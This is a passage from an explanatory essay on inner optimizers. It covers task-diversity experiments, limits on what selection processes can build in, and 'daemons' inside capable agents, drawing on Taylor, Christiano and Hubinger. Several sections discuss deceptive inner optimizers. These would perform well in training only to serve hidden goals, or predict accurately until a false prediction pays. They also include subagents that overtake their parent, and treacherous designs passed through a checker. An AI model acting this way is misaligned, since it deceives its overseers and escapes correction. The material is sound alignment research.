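In 2019, developers used far more computation to train many networks than to run them. Hubinger and colleagues gave this as a reason why most of the optimization would stay with the base optimizer. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have since moved some of the computation to run time, which raises the limit on *x* for these models accordingly.

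### Experiments that vary the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, came close to testing the effect of *N*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on a problem whose best possible answers can be calculated. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers. The network reads up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and one output. The output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the matching hidden number, plus some noise. The network has to predict the next output from the examples so far. Its weights stay the same while it reads, so whatever it learns about the task comes from its input. Researchers call this in-context learning.

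A network could store the training tasks and check which of them fit the examples. This gives the lowest possible error on those tasks but does badly on new ones. The network could instead estimate the hidden numbers from the examples by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works on new tasks. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if they had stored them, and those trained on more tasks moved toward ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples per task made a network rely more on the tasks it had seen, while above it, more examples brought the network closer to ridge regression.

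This is the direction the model predicts, since variety favored working out the answer at run time. It's not direct evidence of inner search, because ridge regression can be a fixed calculation that compares no alternatives. The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that training finds the best split. Above the threshold, the networks had a higher error on their training tasks than they would have had by storing those tasks, so training had not found the solution that best met its objective.

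*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) attributes the switch to learning speed rather than to a limited budget for memorizing. In the paper's small transformer, different parts of the network learned the memorized and the general solution at different rates, and these rates determined which solution prevailed. If larger networks work the same way, *f*(*x*) would have to reflect how quickly gradient descent reaches an inner optimizer as well as how much optimization that takes in total.

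The length of training also matters. In the worked example at *N* = 100, doubling *P* raises direct tuning from 75 to 175 bits per situation and leaves the inner optimizer at 50. Real networks can shift further toward memorizing. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that with a fixed number of tasks, long enough training moves a network from the general solution back to the memorized one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates that in its setting, this return to memorizing no longer happens above about 7,000 tasks.

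These thresholds depend heavily on the network and the problem. Raventós and colleagues found that theirs roughly doubled each time they doubled the length of the hidden list. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) analyzes a simplified transformer and measures variety as the number of tasks divided by the length of the list. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) puts the threshold at a ratio of 1, whatever tasks are used for testing. The threshold therefore grows in proportion to the length of the list in both the theory and the experiments, but for a list of eight numbers the theory would put it at eight tasks, compared with more than 16,000 in the experiments.

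### Whether training can get there

Gradient descent may be unable to reach an inner optimizer even when one would score best. Hubinger and colleagues call this issue *reachability*. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it needs a path of intermediate networks whose performance rises more or less steadily. But an optimization algorithm may need many of its parts in place before it helps at all. For example, a component that proposes plans is of little use without one that scores them.

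This could make the model's prediction wrong. Suppose the inner optimizer in the example requires a fixed 2,500 bits in addition to the *x*². It is then worthwhile once *N* exceeds 100, where the best *x* jumps from 0 to 50. But if the first 2,500 bits bring no improvement, a process that follows the local slope has no slope leading to the inner optimizer, even at *N* = 1,000. When an inner optimizer is hard to reach, the balance therefore shifts toward direct tuning, unless its parts are useful for something else along the way.

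A network trained to predict people may have to reason about how they plan, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. One commenter objected that a system that can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesize as a result. Arithmetic is perhaps a closer comparison to planning, since someone who can follow another person's sums can usually do them too.

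A larger network can represent more algorithms, so training is more likely to find an inner optimizer among them, but it can also memorize more answers, which makes finding one less likely. When Raventós and colleagues made their small transformer wider or deeper, it needed more training tasks before it switched to the general method. Widening their larger transformer made no difference.

### Pressure for short descriptions

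Hubinger and colleagues expect almost every base optimizer to favor simple solutions to some extent, and they argue that this favors inner optimizers, because a search procedure is a compressed version of all the answers it can find. In a maze with 10,000 junctions, each offering a left or a right turn, listing the correct turns takes 10,000 bits, whereas a program that explores passages and backs out of dead ends can be quite short. Strong enough pressure for short programs could produce a general maze solver from training on a single maze. Compression is a separate reason to expect an inner optimizer, since in the worked example an environment with only one kind of situation calls for one of just half a bit.

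The experiments on task variety give this some support. Raventós and colleagues found that with stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero, their networks switched to the general method at a smaller number of tasks, although overall performance got worse.

But gradient descent adjusts a network whose size and number of steps the developers have already fixed, rather than selecting the shortest program. A search inside that network uses computation and memory that could have gone into better rules of thumb, and its short description may not make up for that. The argument from compression is therefore stronger for base optimizers that select for short descriptions, and for tasks like random mazes, which have few shortcuts to learn.

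### Running time and memory

A penalty on running time favors direct tuning, because the network can quickly apply useful rules that the base optimizer worked out in advance. In the worked example at *N* = 100, if the running time for each bit of inner search lowers the score by half a bit's worth, the best *x* falls from 50 to 25. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a task can never be an inner optimizer. Ordinary training imposes a cutoff, since an algorithm that needs more steps than the network has cannot run, but it doesn't usually reward a network for finishing early.

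Memory raises the limit on *x*, because a network that can save intermediate results can continue a search over several steps instead of finishing it in one pass. This favors inner optimization. The 2019 paper's example is a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from each step to the next. A language model can do something similar by writing down partial results and reading them back.

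Developers can also reduce the need for an inner optimizer by writing the search themselves, as they did for AlphaZero. The network then only has to guide that search well, so learning a search of its own would improve its performance less.

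## Why a simple process can produce a more capable one

Gradient descent only follows slopes, and natural selection only keeps whatever reproduces. An argument that such processes can still produce optimizers more capable than themselves needs four premises:

1. A selector only has to score candidates, not understand them.
2. Scoring a candidate is often much easier than finding a good one.
3. The space being searched contains algorithms more capable than the selector.
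4. Enough trials, or a path of gradual improvement, will lead the selector to one of them.

If all four conditions hold for some selector and some task, that selector can produce something more capable than itself at that task. The argument doesn't show how often this happens, which depends mostly on whether the search can find something more capable.

### Scoring without understanding

Someone who has no idea how to write a program that sorts numbers can still test one by running it on a few lists and checking that each output contains the same numbers in increasing order. The test works just as well on a sorting method that nobody has thought of. Natural selection can likewise improve eyes without a theory of optics, as long as animals that see better leave more offspring.

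However, a selector selects only for what it scores. If every test list has three numbers, a program that works on three but fails on four will pass. Some candidates will also run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance, so the tester has to set a time limit, which will reject some slow programs that would have worked.

The score also has to keep rising with skill beyond the level of whoever supplies it. The result of a chess game can separate a superhuman player from a strong one, even if nobody watching understands the moves. But if a mediocre player scores each move by whether he would have made it himself, a perfect copy of him gets the top score and a better player gets a lower one.

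### Scoring versus finding

A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. Hash functions, which scramble data, are similarly easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Many practical problems also have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. Checking a school timetable for clashes is quick, but every known general method of finding a timetable without clashes can take impractically long on hard cases. Most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists, although nobody has proved it.

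An editor introducing Ashby (1956) writes that generating a set of moves or answers is easy and selecting the right ones is hard. Selection can be hard even when each candidate is easy to test, because there may be an enormous number of candidates.

For some tasks, checking a solution is only slightly easier than producing one, or is even harder. Nobody can score a thirty-year economic plan quickly, and even after thirty years it would be hard to separate the plan's effects from those of other events. Natural selection has a milder form of this problem, since it often takes much of an animal's life to find out how well its genes do. The argument is therefore strongest for games, programs and mathematical proofs, where checking a candidate takes seconds.

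### Blind search over short programs

A general programming language can express any known algorithm, so a search over long enough programs covers many algorithms better than blind search, while a search over lookup tables covers none. Neural networks are in between, because their size and number of computation steps limit which algorithms they can run.

For example, suppose that, in some programming language, exactly one 20-bit program sorts lists of any length. A selector generates random 20-bit strings, runs each as a program, and tests the output. There are 2²⁰ such strings, so the selector finds the sorting program after about a million trials on average. At a billion trials a second, this takes about a thousandth of a second.

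Sorting 20 numbers shows how much the selector's method and the program differ. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and the selector's blind search would have to try random ones until it hit the right one, whereas even a crude sorting method needs at most 190 comparisons. Measured against random guessing, each sorted list represents about 61 bits of optimization, three times what it took to find the program. After sorting a thousand lists, the program has supplied 61,000 bits.

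So the program is far more capable at sorting than the loop that produced it, which is a few lines long and contains no sorting method. The program has a much narrower range, since it can't look for other programs. It also follows a fixed procedure, so Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as an optimizer. But the same reasoning applies to any short program that does search, such as the maze solver in their argument about compression.

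If the shortest sorting program is 100 bits long, the selector needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ trials. At a billion trials a second, that takes about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster could find programs only about 20 bits longer in the same time.

Real sorting programs are too long for blind search to find in practice. In ordinary text, 20 bits is less than three characters, so a language with a 20-bit sorting program must already have most of a sorting method built in. Thirteen characters take more than 100 bits. Many different programs may do the same job, which shortens the search because the number of trials depends on the fraction of candidates that work. But even if a thousand different 100-bit programs could sort, the search would still need about 10²⁷ trials. Blind search can therefore find programs more capable than itself,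 but only very simple ones.

A path of gradual improvement removes most of this difficulty. Suppose the 100-bit program consists of five 20-bit parts, and each part raises the score as soon as it is in place. The selector can then find the parts one at a time, in a total of about five million trials. If the parts raise the score only when all five are present, the search again takes about 10³⁰ trials. The length of the search therefore depends on whether partial progress raises the score, which is the issue of reachability.

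### What gradients add

Programs written as text usually offer no path of small improvements to follow. Changing one character of a working program tends to break it, so one program's score is a poor guide to the scores of similar programs. In a neural network, however, a slight change to a weight usually changes the output only slightly. A computer can therefore work backwards through the layers to calculate the slopes for all the weights together. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

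Finding the same slopes by trial and error would mean nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network, which takes a billion extra runs for a network with a billion weights. Changing all the weights at once in a random direction needs only one run, but typically only about 1/√*n* of the step's length lies along the steepest slope, where *n* is the number of weights. For a billion weights that is about 1 part in 30,000, so a small step straight down the steepest slope lowers the error about 30,000 times as much as a typical random downhill step of the same length.

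Gradient descent can make useful changes to billions of weights at once, whereas blind search becomes impractical at around a hundred bits. The process is still simple, because computing the gradient is routine calculus.

But gradients supply only local information, so they don't reveal a much better solution on the other side of a region of high error. Gradient descent also needs a score that changes gradually. A pass-or-fail test of sorting has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so someone has to replace it with a graded one, perhaps based on how far each number is from its proper place. A smooth path is therefore partly the work of the people who chose the score and the architecture.

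### Whether a process can give more than it has

Wiener rejected the view that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. The corresponding view about selection, that it can't produce anything more complex than itself, is hard to maintain. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* contrasts the workings of a whole cat with the far simpler process of "mutate, recombine, reproduce". Yudkowsky finds this difference unsurprising because the simple process has been running for billions of years.

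A better version of the objection is that each round of selection can rule out only so many possibilities, so there may be a limit to how much information selection can build into its products, however large the space of possible algorithms is. Biologists have tried to work out this limit for genomes.

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information by how improbable it would be for the same result to arise by chance. He was one of the first population geneticists to treat natural selection as gaining information about the environment, according to a short history in *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*. When a better gene variant replaces a worse one, the population loses some fitness along the way, because carriers of the worse variant die or leave fewer offspring.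 Kimura called this loss the substitutional load, *L*ₑ, and showed that the information gained is proportional to it:

bits per generation = *L*ₑ ÷ ln 2.

With his estimate of *L*ₑ = 0.199, this gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated roughly 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first published in 1995. If each pair of parents has *n* offspring on average, the long-term gain is at most about

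log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation.

The formula comes from counting survivors. If a pair has 16 offspring and only two survive to replace their parents, selection has cut the possibilities to an eighth, which is 3 bits. With four offspring, it is 1 bit. The limit applies to the whole species, not to each couple, according to LessWrong's wiki summary of a discussion about it.

Worden counts information in observable traits, not in DNA. If a population starts out half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed and ends up all blue-eyed, it has gained one bit. It also gains one bit if the spread of body weights narrows from 10 kg to 5 kg around the same average. All traits share the total gained in each generation, so Worden expects the brain's design to gain less than one bit per generation.

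### One bit per generation, or thousands?

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in a 1999 paper and again in the chapter on sex and evolution in his 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation the population doubles, and then the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With sexual recombination, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

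Genomes with random good and bad positions typically differ by about √*G* in their number of good positions. Removing the less fit half raises the average by a similar amount. Without sex, the survivors' offspring are near-copies of their parents, so selection soon has little variation to act on. Recombination mixes the survivors' genomes and restores that variation, so the next round of selection can produce another large gain.

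Worden argues that MacKay's model has nothing to do with real organisms, because it treats fitness as a sum. A protein works only if its whole sequence folds properly, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any of its enzymes fails. Fitness would then be closer to a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. Worden also objects that MacKay counts good positions in the genome, which no observer could identify, and never defines the information expressed in the organism. MacKay criticized Worden's model for assuming that an individual's genes fix its chance of having offspring regardless of its competitors. Worden thinks this assumption makes little difference, but he accepts that his own proof is not rigorous.

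The dispute also undermined a well-known calculation from Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He assumed one bit of selection per generation and a copying error rate of about one in 10⁸ per DNA base. Since selection has to remove harmful errors as fast as they arise, he concluded that it could maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful bases. At two bits per base, the design of a human being would fit into 25 megabytes. The simulation he wrote to check this didn't give the expected result. Wei Dai rewrote it and found that the amount of information that selection could maintain grew with the inverse *square* of the error rate, which would leave room for all three billion bases of the human genome. Yudkowsky added a warning not to cite his calculation, though he still thought that roughly one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

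More recent work explains much of the disagreement. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, ask how differently a population would probably have turned out without selection. Chance plays a large part in evolution, so they compare the probabilities of all possible outcomes with and without selection, and measure the difference in bits. They prove that the average gain in one generation is at most

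*k* × *N* × *C*.

Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction when selection acts on both parents. *C* is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally the population reproduces. It equals Σ *x w* log₂ *w*, summed over all genotypes, where *x* is a genotype's share of the population and *w* is its fitness relative to the average. *C* is at most the variance in relative fitness divided by ln 2.

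If half of a population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, *C* is 1 bit. The ceiling for a sexual population of 1,000 is then 2,000 bits per generation, while Worden's ceiling is 1 bit when parents have four offspring and lose half of them.

Selection gets close to this ceiling only when it is weak. A population can gain up to *N* bits per unit of the cost of selection when selection on each gene is very weak, but as little as one bit when it is very strong. Suppose a useful gene variant appears in one individual out of 1,024, and only that individual reproduces. The variant takes over in a single generation. This gains 10 bits, because the variant would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking over without selection, but the cost is also 10. Much of the cost of strong selection speeds up a change without making its outcome more likely. Hledík and colleagues say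 this is why Kimura and Worden, who left chance out of their models, arrived at much tighter limits.

In one of their simulations, a population of 40 maintained 88 bits of information across 1,000 places in the genome. Selection barely affected any single place, each of which held only about 0.09 bits, and the total amount of selection was 0.0012 bits per generation. The 88 bits measure how much information selection maintained against mutation, rather than how fast it gained information, but they show how much weak selection can do when spread over many genes.

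One bit per generation therefore seems to be a limit for strong selection on a few genes, not a general law. MacKay's assumption that small effects add up is also more plausible than Worden suggests, at least for differences between organisms that already work. Hledík and colleagues point out that genetic studies commonly find traits influenced by many genes with small effects. Worden's objection is stronger for a new protein or organ, whose parts may have to fit together before they are useful. This work does not show that real species gain thousands of bits of new design in each generation.

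Even the strictest of these limits, Kimura's 10⁸ bits, is a million times the 100 bits that put a program out of reach of blind search. Selection can accumulate that much information because it keeps its gains from one generation to the next.

### "Conservation of information"

William Dembski, a mathematician and leading advocate of intelligent design (the view that living things show evidence of a designer), generalized the objection. In *No Free Lunch* (2002), he drew on Wolpert and Macready's theorem that all search methods, including blind search, perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of scoring candidates.

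In later work with the engineer Robert Marks, Dembski compared a blind search, which succeeds with probability *p*, with a better search that succeeds with probability *q* and so has an advantage of log₂(*q*/*p*) bits. They argued that finding the better search takes at least as many bits as it saves. If the success rates of all the available searches average *p*, at most a fraction *p*/*q* of them can succeed with probability *q* or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. For a 20-bit target, at most about 1 search in 500,000 would succeed at least half the time. Picking such a search at random is a 19-bit problem, hardly easier than hitting the target directly. Dembski concluded that selection only moves information around and that an intelligence must have supplied it.

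In 2007, the geneticist Joe Felsenstein and the mathematician Olle Häggström both accepted the theorem about averages but denied that it applies to biology. In almost all possible ways of assigning scores, neighbouring candidates have unrelated scores. If fitness worked like that, changing one DNA base would on average do as much damage as scrambling the whole genome. But most single changes do much less harm, so similar organisms have similar fitness and gradual improvement can work.

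Dembski can reply that this regularity is itself information and needs an explanation. That may raise a good question about why physics is orderly, but it doesn't show that selection fails in an orderly world. People also use gradient descent because following slopes works on many real problems, not because they picked it at random from all possible search methods.

The claim also doesn't limit how much more capable a product can be than its maker. In the sorting example, the tester's check supplies the target by determining which order counts as correct, and the random search contributes 20 bits. The resulting program can still sort any number of lists that blind search could never sort.

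### Short descriptions and outside information

A short description can specify a very powerful procedure. For example, a program of a few dozen lines can follow every legal continuation of a chess game to the end and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. With enough time, it would play perfectly. Computation limits the program, since no existing computer is nearly fast enough to finish the search, and a longer description wouldn't necessarily make it better.

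The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related point in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He described software that grows mostly by random additions and mechanical copying, while somebody gets to fix a bit of their choice at most *K* times. Far more than *K* bits of the finished software might do something useful, even if it could be said to contain only *K* bits of meaningful information, because the chosen bits interact with all the others. Yudkowsky agreed that a gene can be copied and then altered to do a second job, which produces more working DNA than the number of selected bits would suggest. He still thought that copying errors limited the total.

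An inner optimizer can also get information that the process that trained it never had. Yudkowsky observed that a brain's complexity increases once it is exposed to its environment, although the genome still has to specify its core learning algorithms. Raventós and colleagues trained regression networks that gain information this way on a small scale, when they work out a new task from the examples in their input. So even if training can store only a limited amount of information in a system, the system can learn more afterward.

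### What survives of the objection

The objection is partly right. A system's knowledge of particular facts has to come from its training data, its designers or its own later observations. A network cannot work out the result of a fair lottery drawn after its training ended, however much it searches, unless something in its input reveals it. On problems with no pattern to exploit, inner search would do no better than blind trial, and neither would the process that trained the network.

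The limit described in the objection also affects what kind of capable system a simple process is likely to find. If selection can specify only a limited number of bits, it cannot produce a system that needs millions of precisely chosen details before it does anything useful. A compact procedure that learns most of those details itself requires far fewer bits from selection. A tight limit on what selection can store is therefore some reason to expect systems that learn, and a poor reason to expect weak ones.

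## Whether an intelligent base optimizer can be surpassed by its own parts

A loop that tests random programs can keep a good sorting program without ever learning how to sort, but a base optimizer that reasons can look at what its parts have worked out and use it. In the first of two posts on this case in February 2017, Jessica Taylor argued that an ideal reasoner's parts should pose no danger to it. In the second, twelve days later, she thought this was only sometimes true.

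### A rocket from a simulated civilization

Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), which she describes as mostly a restatement of Paul Christiano's ideas, considers a hypothetical agent, here called the planner, that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The planner can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. Although the aliens have their own goals, they may still have a reason to supply a rocket that reaches Neptune, for example because a working rocket is useful for almost any goal. But the design might include robots that will pursue the aliens' goals after launch.

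The planner could reasonably believe that the aliens are better at rocketry than it is. Taylor thinks people with powerful enough computers might be in the same position, since their easiest way to solve hard mathematical problems could be to run an AI that doesn't share their goals. But she finds the planner's belief odd because the aliens are only a computation that the planner is running, and it isn't clear why thinking about someone who thinks about rockets should work better than thinking about rockets directly.

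Her argument that it shouldn't is about *logical facts*, which computation alone can settle, such as the millionth digit of π. The aliens start with what the planner told them about rocketry and work out the rest inside the simulation. The planner runs every step of that simulation, so in principle it can learn every logical fact that the aliens learn. Once it has, it can choose the best design by its own criteria. The aliens' advice then adds nothing, so the planner has no reason to listen to them and they can't manipulate it.

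If this is right, the planner always has all the information that any of its parts has. A part might be faster at some narrow task, but it could not outperform the planner by using information the planner lacks.

### The hash test

Taylor then built a toy model in which the planner can't see what the aliens know. A rocket design is a string of bits. A hash function scrambles the string, and the rocket works if the scrambled version begins with 100 zeros. The design is treacherous if the first bit of the original string is a 1. The planner cares most about getting a working rocket, but also prefers one that isn't treacherous. The aliens want a treacherous one. They know two working designs, one safe and one treacherous, while the planner knows none.

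The planner would have to try about 10³⁰ strings to find a working design on its own, which is too many to search, but it can check any given string with a single hash. So the aliens send only the treacherous design, and the planner confirms that its hash has the 100 zeros and builds it.

Suppose a working rocket is worth 10 points to the planner, and treachery subtracts 1. The planner gets 0 without the aliens and 9 with their advice. If it could read both designs for itself, it would pick the safe one and get 10.

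The planner can see that the first bit is a 1, so it knows the design is treacherous. It accepts the design anyway because the alternative is no rocket. Taylor assumes that both sides follow causal decision theory, meaning each picks the action with the best consequences from that point on. A planner that could commit in advance to refusing treacherous designs might do better, but only if the aliens also had some use for a safe rocket, and in her model they have none.

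The aliens succeed only because they can see the two designs and the planner can't. Taylor calls this assumption "pretty weird" for an idealized agent. If the aliens found the designs by searching, the planner's own computer did all the hashing, and both strings were in its memory at some point. An agent that could recognize them there would avoid the problem.

A similar theorem applies to a game in which a person can switch off an AI that shares the person's goal but may have different information. If one of them knows everything the other knows, that one can safely decide alone, even if neither knows the full situation. So complete access to the other side's knowledge matters here too.

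### Parts that know something first

Real reasoning methods may not give the whole system this access. Taylor's example is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which the traders are programs. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the probability the inductor assigns to the statement.

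Suppose one trader has a fast test for prime numbers. It can buy shares in "this number is prime" while the market still prices them at ten cents. As it makes money, its trades gain influence, and prices move toward the truth. But the test affects the inductor's prices only through these trades, so for a while one part of the inductor identifies primes more accurately than the inductor as a whole.

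That lead can't last forever, because by definition no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from a logical inductor while risking only a limited amount. But this guarantee applies only in the long run, so it may not help with a trader that is ahead today.

Taylor suggests that a better algorithm might take account of every logical fact it computes while running, so that no part has information that the whole lacks. The main obstacle she sees is that simulating agents with different values might be the most efficient way to reason about some unrelated subject, with no direct way to extract what they learn. This would contradict the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. An agent with the wrong goals could then match the capabilities of others only by delegating some of its reasoning to agents with different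 goals.

Even a planner with full access might not understand what it sees. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes how hard it can be for an agent to judge another's work, even if the judge is smarter. For example, a brilliant painter who wants original pictures may not notice that one is a copy of a work she has never seen. LessWrong's copy of the article considers also letting the judge see the other agent's thought processes. The judge could then use all the information the other agent has, but would need to understand something about how that agent's mind works.

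A commenter on Taylor's post raised the issue of computing time. Suppose the exact solution to a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, while a shortcut that the planner only partly understands takes *n*² steps and has a small, unknown bias. For *n* = 100, the shortcut takes 10,000 steps instead of about 10³⁰. The commenter thought it might make sense to treat such a shortcut as a hostile agent with private information. The reply was that the planner must have some reason to trust the shortcut, and that this would probably let it learn what the shortcut had worked out. The commenter agreed, but added that learning this might also take an unreasonably long time.

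This seems to be the most serious objection to Taylor's first argument. The planner uses shortcuts only because its time is limited, and they may no longer save time if it has to understand everything they compute. How often this happens is unclear. The commenter compared the question to the unsolved problem of whether every solution that is easy to check is also easy to find, but offered the comparison only as an intuition.

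### An immune system

In her second post, Taylor expected maximally efficient agents to contain daemons and to spend some of their resources defending themselves. She pictured an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top and subagents with narrower goals below it, which have subagents of their own. At each level, a goal may get corrupted as it is passed down, which produces a daemon.

Defences use resources, so one might expect an agent that has them to lose to one that doesn't. Taylor answers with an analogy to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but it then can't gather food. If it somehow could, it would need protection against cancers of its own. Any organism that does what whales do has to spend resources on such protection, so cancer doesn't put whales at a disadvantage compared with whatever might replace them. Similarly, a daemon that takes over an AI has to keep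 its own parts under control or lose to them in turn. Unless this goes on forever, it ends with some agent whose defences work.

The analogy supports a claim about competition, but it doesn't show that any particular agent is safe, since an individual whale may still die of cancer. Even if every efficient agent needs defences, the one that ends up with good defences may be a daemon.

Taylor also describes an agent that would fail to defend against an attack by its own subagents. The agent's goal is only about an idealized computer, but it runs on a real memory chip, where rapid repeated access to one row can flip bits in the next. The agent would guard against every attack possible on the ideal computer but ignore this one, which its subagents could use.

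Defence may also take more resources as the system grows. Taylor asks what would happen if the world spent 10% more on protecting itself from nations, each nation spent 10% more on protecting itself from cities, and so on down to the organelles inside cells. The total would grow by far more than 10%. For example, if every agent has ten subagents, a system with a million parts at the bottom has six levels below the top, and six increases of 10% come to 60% if added or 77% if compounded. A system with a trillion parts has twelve levels, which gives 120% or 214%. Taylor wasn't sure how realistic this was, but thought that its plausibility alone would hinder a formal analysis.

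Christiano replied that it might be "daemons all the way down." An agent that came from such a process would lose something whenever its parts overtook it, but would on average gain as much by overtaking others, so it might accept the losses. A daemon could try to keep the gains and avoid the losses by building strong defences, but in a competitive enough environment, rivals that didn't put resources into defence would beat it. Christiano thought this was the most likely way for the orthogonality thesis to fail, because efficient agents would all end up serving whatever mixture of goals efficient daemons tend to have.

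He was less worried about the overhead in practice. If it grows with the logarithm of a system's complexity, as it does when the overheads of the levels add up, nobody could prove that a defended agent is as efficient as an undefended one in the limit. But he thought the overhead was quite unlikely to be large enough to be an unrecoverable problem now.

Another commenter doubted that a well-built mind would develop sophisticated daemons at all. The human visual system is a powerful product of optimization, yet it never seems to attempt a takeover, and it would be silly to call an optical illusion a daemon. This is good evidence that a mind can have very capable parts that aren't daemons. It is weaker evidence about parts that make plans, since early visual processing doesn't appear to make any.

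### Solomonoff induction and too much computation

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction. It gives every program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. It drops each program that gets an observation wrong and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. No computer can carry this out in full, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever.

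No program in the vote can be much more accurate overall than the vote itself. One can measure a predictor's error on each observation as log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what actually happened. If a program ℓ bits long gets everything right, its starting weight in the vote is at least 2^(−ℓ), so the vote's total error can never exceed ℓ bits. A perfect 1,000-bit program can therefore beat the vote by at most 1,000 bits, however many predictions they make.

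In *Open question* (2018), Christiano is "pretty convinced" that Solomonoff induction has a daemon problem, which he attributes to "too much compute". A program's weight depends on its length and not on its running time, so a short program that runs for a trillion years counts as much as an equally short one that finishes in a second. Such a program could simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that somebody is using programs like the one simulating them to make predictions, and predict well until a false prediction would serve their goals. The program would lose its weight once the truth was known, but a single false prediction might be enough to achieve those goals.

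Despite the limit on total error, a program that is never far ahead in accuracy could influence a decision at a critical moment. This would be a matter of control more than of capability.

The base optimizer may also be vulnerable to a part it understands. Arbital's page *distant SIs* considers an AI that models far-off superintelligences in detail. The AI might become convinced that one of them is simulating it and controls what is real. Or it might predict that a simulated superintelligence would do something terrible unless the AI changed its own goals, and so give in to blackmail. The AI would then be vulnerable because it understood the other mind. Taylor's planner is safe because it can use the aliens' knowledge without doing what they want, but an agent that responds to threats may be unable to do one without the other.

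### Whether the smallest circuit can contain a daemon

If the trouble comes from too much computation, selecting for the least computation might avoid it. Christiano asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a set of simple logic gates connected without loops. Each gate works once per input, so the number of gates measures how much computation the circuit does.

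Christiano suspects that the answer is no. Suppose a daemon predicts someone's behaviour well only because this serves some other goal. It must use some gates to decide whether to predict well. A circuit that predicted well without making that decision would be smaller and perform equally well. The part of the daemon that makes the prediction must itself be such a circuit. Christiano links this idea to Taylor's first post and calls his version an easy one, because taking the smallest circuit is equivalent to considering every possible way of extracting what the daemon knows, without counting the computation the search would require.

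A daemon's calculations may be so tangled, or so deliberately scrambled, that no efficient procedure could separate the useful part from the rest. A reader replied that a proof needs to show only that a smaller circuit exists, not how to find it quickly. This is correct, but such a proof is harder to find, because the natural approach is to show how to build the smaller circuit. A real agent would also still have to find the circuit before it could use it.

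Another commenter thought that saving computation might sometimes favour daemons. The example was the smallest circuit that does as well as human beings at leaving descendants in some range of environments. Working out every action from the goal of having descendants would take a lot of computation. It might take less to build in goals such as eating tasty food and making friends, which the circuit would keep pursuing even in environments where they no longer helped it leave descendants. Christiano agreed that this was important and said that his argument plausibly applied only to a daemon that does the assigned task as a means to its own ends.

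A daemon's preferences might also require almost no extra code or computation. A program that finds the shortest route through a list of cities by trying every route has to try the routes in some order. If several routes are equally short, trying those that start in a particular city first will favour that city without extra computation. The daemon's preference would affect the result only some of the time, but removing it wouldn't make the program smaller.

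### Small circuits that learn

Hubinger addresses Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He first explains why selecting for short programs is risky. Many very short programs are powerful optimizers with simple goals, and for a complex enough task, the shortest solution is probably one of them. Most simple goals aren't the intended one. A program with an unintended goal may still do well in training because being selected serves that goal. But it has to keep checking whether training is over, which takes time, so one might hope that a heavy penalty on computation would eliminate it.

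Hubinger argues that this hope fails when the task involves learning. Suppose the task is to classify new images using the labelled examples that come with them. A circuit could store a separate answer for every set of examples. If each answer takes 1,000 gates and a general learning procedure takes a million, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 1,000 sets. With enough different sets, the smallest circuit therefore contains a learning procedure, which searches for a model that fits the examples and then runs it.

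The penalty on computation applies to the whole circuit, so it favours a fast *search*. But the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest *model*. It might look for short models instead, because they are easier to find, and the model it finds would then carry the risk that comes with short programs. Hubinger concludes that if the fastest way to do some natural set of tasks is to learn, and that learning produces a deceptive model on at least one of them, then there is a task whose smallest circuit is also deceptive.

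One reader asked why the smallest circuit would learn at all, since it could have a good policy built in. People use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write a direct program, but such a program might be faster. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are infinitely many such functions, so no table can hold all the answers, and he would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent. The reader accepted that a table wouldn't work but still expected good rules of thumb to beat a general search.

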